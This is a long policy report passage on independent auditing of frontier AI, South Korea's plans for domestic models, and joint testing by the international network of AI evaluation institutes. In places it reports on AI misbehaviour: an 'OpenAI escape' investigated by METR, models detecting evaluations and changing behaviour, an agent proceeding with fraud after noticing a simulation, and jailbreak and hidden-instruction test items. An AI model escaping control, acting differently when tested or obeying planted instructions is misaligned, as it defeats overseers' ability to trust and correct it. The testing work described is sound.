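An auditor that depends on fees from developers has a reason to keep them happy. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may still hope for next year's contract or access to the next model. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

The same problem has already appeared in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with staff inside Anthropic to attack new models and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed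 yet.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to have the access of senior company staff, control over what they write, and no other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that compete for such work, but the condition is reasonable and common in financial auditing.

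Small non-profits depend on developers too. METR's investigation of the OpenAI escape used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. An independent investigator can thus need help from the company under investigation to afford the work, though the credits don't show that METR softened its findings.

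The voluntary safety pact between President Trump and the industry will make such arrangements more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls were working. Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for standards on those controls. They may therefore choose the auditors before settling what the auditors will check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. That is a fair question,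 although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

### Three ways to separate the auditor from the client

Brundage and colleagues don't endorse a particular way to pay auditors, though they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Other proposals are more specific.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. Developers who opted in would pay a fee to support the system but could not choose their auditor. The auditor would reach the findings, and the government would oversee its work. This removes the most obvious source of bias, because an auditor that displeased one developer could still get its next assignment. But a developer that feared a bad result could stay out, unless a law or large customers made membership worthwhile. The Federation argues for private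 auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, yet the federal clearinghouse would decide who gets the work and could itself come under partisan pressure.

**Federally funded research centres**, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work for the US government under long-term agreements. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for Executive Order 14409, the Defense Department would choose the centres and the government would pay them, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. The centres don't need money from developers, their agreements restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. They may also make recruitment easier. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that such a centre can compete with industry for staff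 in ways an ordinary government office cannot. This arrangement offers the strongest protection against commercial pressure but none against political pressure. A centre that depends on the Defense Department for its contracts would find it hard to contradict the department, and a foreign government would have no claim on the centre's reports.

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. TÜV organisations now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) adapt the idea in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would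 run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period. The assessors would judge the model, but the developer would still decide whether to release it unless a regulator or insurer intervened.

Even the smallest contribution could pay for several AAL-2 audits a year at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Anthropic's planned spending on Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in the plan. The industry can evidently afford independent assessment but lacks a neutral way to pay for it.

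The plan initially leaves out an important part of the German system it is based on, the inspectors' financial stake in their work. The boiler association insured the machines it inspected, so a careless inspection could cost it money. Assessors paid from an AI fund would risk only their reputation. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge less for well-tested models, but they concede that AI's risks are harder to insure than a car's because one failure could harm people worldwide at once.

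South Korea could copy the research-centre model most easily, since its AI safety institute already belongs to a state research institute. It would have to fund the work itself, and would gain an assessor that doesn't depend on developers for money. A clearinghouse or common fund would be more useful if several countries shared it, because American developers have little reason to pay into a separate one for every market.

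### DualChem and the firm on both sides

A conflict of interest can also arise before any audit begins, when someone writes the test. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with the American testing body in October 2026, is a good case. According to FedScoop, it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same laboratory procedure can produce useful or harmful substances.

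Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low.

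The government and Scale divided the work sensibly. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied the skill to build the test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues favour this kind of joint work where a test needs both specialist skill and official secrets. They also warn that an outside organisation may produce favourable assessments if it depends on AI companies for business.

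Scale builds testing systems for both private and public customers, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49 per cent stake in it. Such a firm could favour a client when choosing questions or scoring answers, and it could leak the questions. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train models on it. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that Scale holds information its customers would value. FedScoop's account does not suggest that Scale has abused this position, and the results are not flattering to the industry. A government buying such a test could protect itself at fairly low cost by taking custody of the questions, having a second group rescore a sample of answers and requiring the firm to disclose its clients.

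### Countries without auditors of their own

The supply of auditors is small and concentrated. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI at specialised organisations, including the British and American government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. A South Korean ministry that hired one of these organisations would no longer have to take the developer's word, but it would depend on another foreign organisation with few competitors.

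The new dependence could also fail at the same time as the old one. Under an order like the one of June 2026, a Korean auditor would lose access even while working in San Francisco. An American auditor might keep its access, but the US government could restrict what the auditor told clients abroad.

The paper's scheme is mainly for developers that keep their weights private, and the paper reports no known outside testing of Chinese models before release. A country that relies on open-weight Chinese models can test them itself but has little prospect of sending auditors into the companies that made them.

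Supporters reply that public rules can create the missing auditors. If a government accredits firms and requires their reports, investors and engineers have a reason to enter the field. An August article in Fortune (2026) makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, and predicts that independent verification would become its own profession. California's legislature has passed a bill that would have the state certify independent verifiers by January 2028. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already creates some demand for auditors. Developers that sign it must obtain outside evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified assessors, and a January report in Fortune (2026) notes that they must give those assessors free access.

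Other countries would have a base to build on. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments accredit evaluators, introduce them to developers and supply public testing tools. They also point out that writing a test often requires less access than running one, and that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. A firm in Seoul could therefore write good tests in Korean before any American company gave it access to an unreleased model. Universities could supply many of the first auditors, since Brundage and colleagues think academic researchers already have much of the necessary technical skill.

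Frontier audits alone would be a small market. If a country required one AAL-1 audit a year from each of five developers, the whole national industry would earn $1.5 million to $3 million a year from these audits at the paper's prices. If one firm did all five for equal fees, each client would provide 20 per cent of its audit income, but the accounting rules that Brundage and colleagues cite treat 10 or 15 per cent from one client as a threat to independence. Domestic auditors would therefore need other work, such as testing the AI systems that local hospitals, banks and ministries use. That work is probably a better foundation for the industry, because local knowledge is an advantage and auditors don't need a foreign developer's permission.

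Accreditation does much less to give auditors access to developers' models. The EU can set conditions for selling in its very large market, but a smaller country has to rely on its purchasing contracts or the companies' goodwill. A Korean certificate would be evidence of an auditor's skill, but the auditor would still need a company in California to provide the model, and would also need an American licence if the June controls returned.

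## The case for building domestic models first

A government with its own model can retrain it, test it for as long as it likes and switch it off without permission from American companies or the US government. Advocates of domestic models also argue that a country that cannot build and run advanced AI will never be able to judge or control foreign models, because it will lack the skilled people and have nothing to use instead. South Korea is acting on something close to this view. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier model project in 2027.

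### The seminar in Seoul

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies warned publicly that AI could advance beyond human control. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council that coordinates AI policy, responded on 1 October with a seminar on whether the country should slow AI development. About 70 people attended, including science ministry officials and Korean AISI staff. *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조* (김, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reports that the committee opposed slowing down. Under a slogan that translates roughly as "speed with responsibility", it said the country should keep developing models to catch up with foreign companies while building the means to assess and control them.

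Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chairman, called safe frontier capability a necessity. His reasons were largely industrial. He wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers and an irreplaceable part of the supply chain.

Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the AI company Upstage, took the firmest position. He argued that AI was moving towards systems that improve themselves, and that slowing down at home would make the gap with large foreign companies permanent and deepen Korean dependence on them. According to 서 (2026), in the iNews24 article *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*, Kim wanted the country to acquire self-improving AI first and only then consider safeguards and a slower pace, in line with the rest of the world. Upstage is competing for state support to build a national model, so it would gain directly from a policy of catching up. The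 order he proposes is also risky, because a country that postpones safeguards until it has caught up may never introduce them, and delaying them is especially unwise for AI that can improve itself.

Korean rules classify AI by its area of use or by the computing power behind it. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that neither category fits a general-purpose model whose abilities are hard to predict. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that support his point about computing power. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer could match a model's performance with an eighth of the computing, and a fixed legal threshold might no longer cover the new model.

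Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, called for Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently, and for international cooperation. Neither his proposal nor Choi's requires a Korean frontier model. Of the four, only Kim clearly put building ahead of safeguards.

### What building would add to testing

Developers first train a large model on an enormous amount of text, then shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. People who have done this work know how a model picks up a dangerous ability, how a developer can prepare it for a familiar test, and which records would reveal that preparation. A tester without this experience can measure a model's score, but may not think to ask how the developer obtained it.

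Control over training also allows experiments that are impossible on a finished foreign product. Researchers could train two versions of a model that differ in one ingredient and see whether it makes the model better at recognising tests. This would help with the problem Rost describes, that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. An outsider might notice the change in a closed model, but could not rerun the training to find its cause.

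Builders may also get more say in the rules. *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (김, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to set standards for testing frontier models and handling accidents. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the Korean AISI, told the same reporter that South Korea needs both frontier technology and evaluation skill soon if it wants to take part in international talks on governing AI.

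The most practical benefit of a domestic model is that it would provide a fallback if Washington cut off access again, as it did in June. It would also make a bad test result easier to act on, because a health ministry can hardly order hospitals to stop using a foreign model if they have nothing to replace it with.

South Korea's planned security model is a modest version of this fallback. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced it on 16 July at a briefing chaired by the president. Developers would further train existing Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. The ministry aimed to start using the model in the public sector before the end of 2026 and then decide whether to make it available to private companies, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public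 sector this year* (Lee, 2026).

A model like this could help defenders with routine work such as reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first. It would probably not replace Mythos. Even Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, did much worse than the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested it on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore describe a trailing national capability as a minimum rather than parity.

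### The Galileo precedent

Allies have built their own version of an American technology before. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when the whole world depends on something one state controls, even that state's friends will duplicate it, because they can never fully trust its assurances. They think trust is harder still in AI, where the supplier is a private firm that also answers to shareholders and creditors.

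Galileo helps explain why allies want their own models, but it is weaker evidence that they can have them. A navigation system's job changes little from year to year, so a second system remains a full substitute as long as its owners maintain it, whereas a frontier model starts falling behind as soon as it is finished. Europe also paid for Galileo jointly, so its success is little evidence of what South Korea could sustain alone. Woodward and Rogoyski use Galileo to warn producer states against provoking a wasteful scramble, and do not recommend that each country build its own frontier model.

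### What the frontier costs

Cost estimates for AI go out of date quickly, and some of the newest come from South Korea's budget. In July, Bae estimated that a model in Mythos's class would require about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and that the hardware alone would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Korean developers were then receiving state support equivalent to 500 to 735 processors. Six weeks later, the draft budget for 2027 put the price of 10,000 such processors at 3.85 trillion won, a tenth more, and added 800 billion won for training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Participating companies must match the state's investment with private money. The ministry planned to invite applications once parliament passed the budget and to choose where to invest around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어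 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

The Korean figures work out to more than $250,000 per processor. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000, or $30,000 to $50,000 each. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the Korean order is for a new generation of chips and its price may include more of the surrounding equipment. But a finance ministry that budgeted from the lower price could need at least five times what it had set aside.

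Buying the hardware also costs more than training one model, because the same processors can train several. Researchers usually count only the energy and the share of the hardware's working life that a training run uses up as the cost of training. Epoch AI, a research group, used this measure and found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. Part of that work dates from 2024, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite more recent estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier model and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for one in late 2027.

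The rapid growth in training costs is a bigger obstacle than the initial price. Suppose South Korea could pay for a full frontier training run in 2027 and then kept its budget level. By 2029 the same money would cover about a sixth of a frontier run at the slower growth rate (2.4 × 2.4 = 5.8) and about a twelfth at the faster one (3.5 × 3.5 = 12.3). Growth may slow as developers run short of power, capital and data, but the country would still have to reinvest every year. According to 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*, Ha has conceded that the private sector cannot compete in AI on its own anywhere outside the United States and China. He hopes that paying users will eventually let the state withdraw.

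Building a model that trails the frontier is much cheaper than building one at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that, with better algorithms and hardware, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original cost tens of millions to train. A determined state can therefore build a model that is somewhat behind the frontier.

South Korea may already be aiming lower. In July the minister used Mythos as the benchmark, but by October the project's stated aim was to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. If it succeeds, the country will have a model whose training it controls from start to finish, which would have some value for a security ministry. But Korean testers can already download the Chinese models and examine them as closely as they like, so the project would improve their ability to test models less than one would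 expect for its price.

### Foreign chips and foreign partners

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. All 50 of the top-ranked models in the index came from those two countries. That second finding may be out of date, because in August the science ministry reported that Motif 3, from the Korean start-up Motif Technologies, ranked tenth in the world on a different index and first among models from outside the United States and China.

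Korean engineers can evidently make good models, but they make them mostly on American processors. The same is true of national programmes elsewhere. About 70 per cent of the projects in the think tank's index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent about $148 billion on AI since early 2024, and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A domestic model replaces dependence on a foreign service with dependence on foreign hardware. This is still an improvement. Fable 5 became unavailable at once, but a processor already in a Korean data centre keeps running after an export ban, so the ban would instead affect the next generation of the model.

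Tanner, Kerry and colleagues conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, reduces the worst ones and spreads the rest among several partners. They class South Korea as a specialist that is strong in some layers, including computing hardware, but heavily dependent on others. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both think tanks behind the report, and all four would lose business if countries became self-sufficient. However, Woodward and Rogoyski reached a similar conclusion without outside funding.

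### The national model programme so far

South Korea has been paying companies to build models since 2025, which provides some evidence of how building models affects a country's ability to evaluate them. The programme began with five teams and eliminates them in stages. By August 2026 three remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and the government promised them about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for the second half of the year (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif had the best international benchmark result but was eliminated because experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points and the judges found its model less usable.

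The judging drew complaints. Of the 40 points for benchmarks, 25 came from an index run by a foreign company, Artificial Analysis, and 15 from a Korean state agency. When critics alleged that teams had tuned their models to the tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* that the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation and that the ministry left the scores unchanged. Ha said in September that both rounds had shortcomings and that the methods needed to improve.

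An international index is a sensible way to compare Korean models with foreign ones. But after a year of building models, the government still turned to a foreign company to find out whether its own contractors had gamed a test. Building models had trained engineers at the companies but had not given the government an equally strong team of evaluators, which it would have to fund and recruit separately.

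### Separating the layers

Woodward and Rogoyski propose asking what a country controls, and at what cost, instead of treating sovereignty as a single condition. They rule out frontier training for states that start with little capability, and estimate the cost of the other options separately.

| What the country controls | Rough cost | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
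| Training of frontier models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Loss of access to the most capable models | Supply of foreign chips |
| Domestic hosting of open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign service | A gap between the hosted model and the frontier |
| Data and governance | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data | Access to the models themselves |
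| Adaptation of open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect of local languages and needs | Flaws inherited from the original model |
| Evaluation and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge a model | Access to closed models |

Hosting looks affordable by Korean standards. The 2027 budget sets aside 250 billion won, less than $200 million, for a public chatbot and AI agents based on Korean models. That covers renting about 2,000 B200 processors, which officials expect to serve ten million people a day. A ministry that wanted only a fallback for its own critical systems could manage with far fewer. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors working together to run Kimi K3.

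Hosting works as insurance only if the country prepares before it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because another state can close a download site as easily as a paid service. They also advise governments to practise switching critical systems over, and organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states.

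Their cost figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and their advice suits a country starting from nothing better than it suits South Korea, which already has several teams that can train large models. South Korea must choose how much further to go. The 4.7 trillion won is almost nineteen times the budget for the public chatbot and agents, and it would secure only the most expensive layer.

### Whether a tester must have trained a model

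Britain is a counterexample to the claim that only those who build frontier models can evaluate them. It hosts no independent frontier developer, yet its institute tests the leading American models and helped to assess Kimi K3. The institute can recruit from a pool of experts that many countries lack, because Google DeepMind began in London and Britain is strong in research. Even so, having some experts in the country was enough, and the state did not have to own a frontier model.

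How much training experience a tester needs also depends on the job. Running an established benchmark takes careful engineering but no experience of building models. Drawing out a model's full ability often requires retraining it on examples of the task, which testers can learn to do on open-weight models. Finding out why a model recognises that it is being tested may require training small models from scratch, which a university or one of the Korean teams could do with the processors it already has. Only a deep audit of a frontier developer's training records clearly requires someone who has worked on a very large training run, and a few experienced recruits could lead that work.

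South Korea could get many of these people from its own programme. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif have trained large models and lost their places in the competition. Engineers on loan from these companies would give the Korean AISI much of the experience that advocates of building say it needs. They should not, however, assess the rivals that beat their companies.

The frontier project could also make independence harder, because the government intends to take equity in a company whose model its own institute may have to test. An unfavourable result would then reduce the value of a public investment, giving officials some of the same reasons to play it down that they now suspect foreign developers of having.

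## The case for testing models together with other states

A government that owns part of an AI company could ask a foreign institute with no financial stake in the company to repeat its test of the company's model and compare results. Supporters of joint testing want governments to do this routinely and to divide up the testing of American and Chinese models.

### Why governments would pool the work

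Skilled testers are scarce, and if ten institutes each build their own chemistry test, those testers do much the same work ten times and developers receive ten requests. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site soon after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, suggested that countries might instead specialise by region or subject.

The argument is strongest for languages. To judge a model's answers in Telugu or Kiswahili, a tester needs native speakers who can tell a polite refusal from an evasion. Canada has supplied Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese speakers for joint tests, Kenya has supplied Kiswahili speakers and Singapore has supplied Malay speakers. Hardly any institute could cover all these languages alone.

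Testing together might also help states get access to models. A developer can ignore one institute, as Anthropic reportedly did when it released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, but ten governments asking together, all of them customers, would be harder to ignore. This argument is still mostly theoretical. The institutes' joint publications deal with methods rather than demands for access, and every model they have named in their exercises was already available to the public.

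Finally, an attacker can sit in one country, use a model hosted in a second and break into a hospital's network in a third. Whoever notices first has to tell the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for China's World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

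### The international network

Governments announced a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

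Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science compare methods, run joint tests and write guidance. In February 2026 they published a list of points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. They agreed that testers should state what a test is for, report it in enough detail for others to repeat it, check transcripts for errors and take account of different languages. They did not settle how much testers should disclose, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. The American government put the list on its own site, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so it had not abandoned the network.

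The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance on choosing benchmarks, eliciting a model's best performance and keeping logs. This work is scientific, and it does not give the network the right to demand models from developers or results from members.

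### The first exercise: three laboratories, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and a test of ability in fourteen languages (MMMLU). The teams knew the first two were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to learn whether three laboratories would get the same score. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores differed.

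| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States | Why the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | How software extracted the answers, and limits on their length |
| Reading comprehension (F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and completeness) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | How each team wrote its prompts |

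The mathematics result is surprising because Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples. The teams found the cause only after all three had shared their code and read the transcripts together. In the reading test, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The difference of more than nine points between the American and British reading scores therefore came largely from elicitation, with no mistake involved.

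A ministry that received only one of these scores could not have known how much of it was due to the testers rather than the model. The benchmarks were harmless and had clear right answers, so testers could easily disagree more over a test of hacking or biological knowledge.

Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

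### The second exercise: ten languages

The network presented its next exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore led the main part, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked its grades.

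Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. At least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

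The automated grader was least reliable where an institute would most like to save on staff. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 6.7 per cent in Korean. Models often gave a warning and then the harmful help anyway, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In Farsi, where a blunt refusal can seem rude, the grader missed refusals that came in the middle of a reply.

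Local law also caused problems. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A prompt like this can penalise a model for helping with something legal.

Most of the scores come from a single run, and some languages had very few graders, so they are a rough guide at best. They are more useful for showing the ways a translated test can go wrong.

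Britain led a second part on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. South Korea and Japan translated material to test whether the language affected hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the procedure but gives no cyber scores. It reports that the teams saved time by agreeing on prompts and software at the start, as the pilot had taught them to do.

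### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025, nine members tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested agents in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file or a list of messages to publish that included a password.

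*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed about 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. The failures include both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English ended in one of these two ways. A more capable agent could therefore have scored higher without being more cautious.

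The two automated graders disagreed with people on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Several times an agent also noticed that it was in a simulation. One of these agents went ahead with a fraudulent application while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

Besides translating and grading, South Korea's institute ran one agent at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared smaller and larger versions of other models. The larger ones were generally safer, though one did worse on fraud, possibly because the automated graders made mistakes. France tried a different model and a simpler grading prompt.

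The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-source models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature hurt one model but not the other. The full report says the affected model was Model E, while the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, says it was Model F. The slip is minor, but outside readers cannot rerun the test to settle it because the network kept the models' real names secret.

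All of these models are far behind the frontier of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise by the network. South Korea and Singapore followed up on their own because they wanted more realistic tasks after the third exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. It reports that across twelve tasks, in areas such as customer service, agents could finish the work correctly and still mishandle data.

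### Who actually ran the models

Taking part in a joint test does not make a country able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises and distinguished the authority to decide what to test and how to score it from the authority to control the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. The countries that led each exercise had both.

Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and took on a larger role in the third, writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system, and no record shows Kenya running a model in any exercise. No record shows Canada running one either, so national wealth alone cannot explain why some countries did not run models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted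 a larger part.

One recommendation is that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work. This would sacrifice some of the benefit of pooling, since members divide the work so that they don't all have to do everything. A less demanding rule would be for each member to rerun a sample of the tests that matter most to it. South Korea has come close to this. It graded and translated in the second exercise, ran its own variations in the third and then designed a test with Singapore.

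### Proposals for stronger institutions

The network can improve tests but has no power over developers or governments. Four proposals go further, each with a different purpose for cooperation.

Britain's proposal is the nearest in time. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact". Its core principle is permanent human control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported in September that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker.

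Incident reporting would fill a gap, but the G20 includes both the United States and China, and Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order also carries a risk at home, because if the talks drag on, Britain's institute will have to keep relying on developers' goodwill.

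China has its own body for international cooperation on AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised that it would bring cooperation to Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets the organization as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. The paper criticises both Beijing and Washington for concentrating on who may have the models rather than on what the models do. Chinese firms publish model weights, which gives poorer countries something to test, but joining a Chinese-led body would not by itself give those countries the staff or computers to test them.

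An older plan, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), borrows from nuclear inspection. It proposes an International AI Agency that would develop out of the institutes' network. The agency would first agree on safeguards with governments, then monitor compliance, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would enforce the safeguards by allowing only states with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips. Losing access to these chips would be a serious penalty, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making them.

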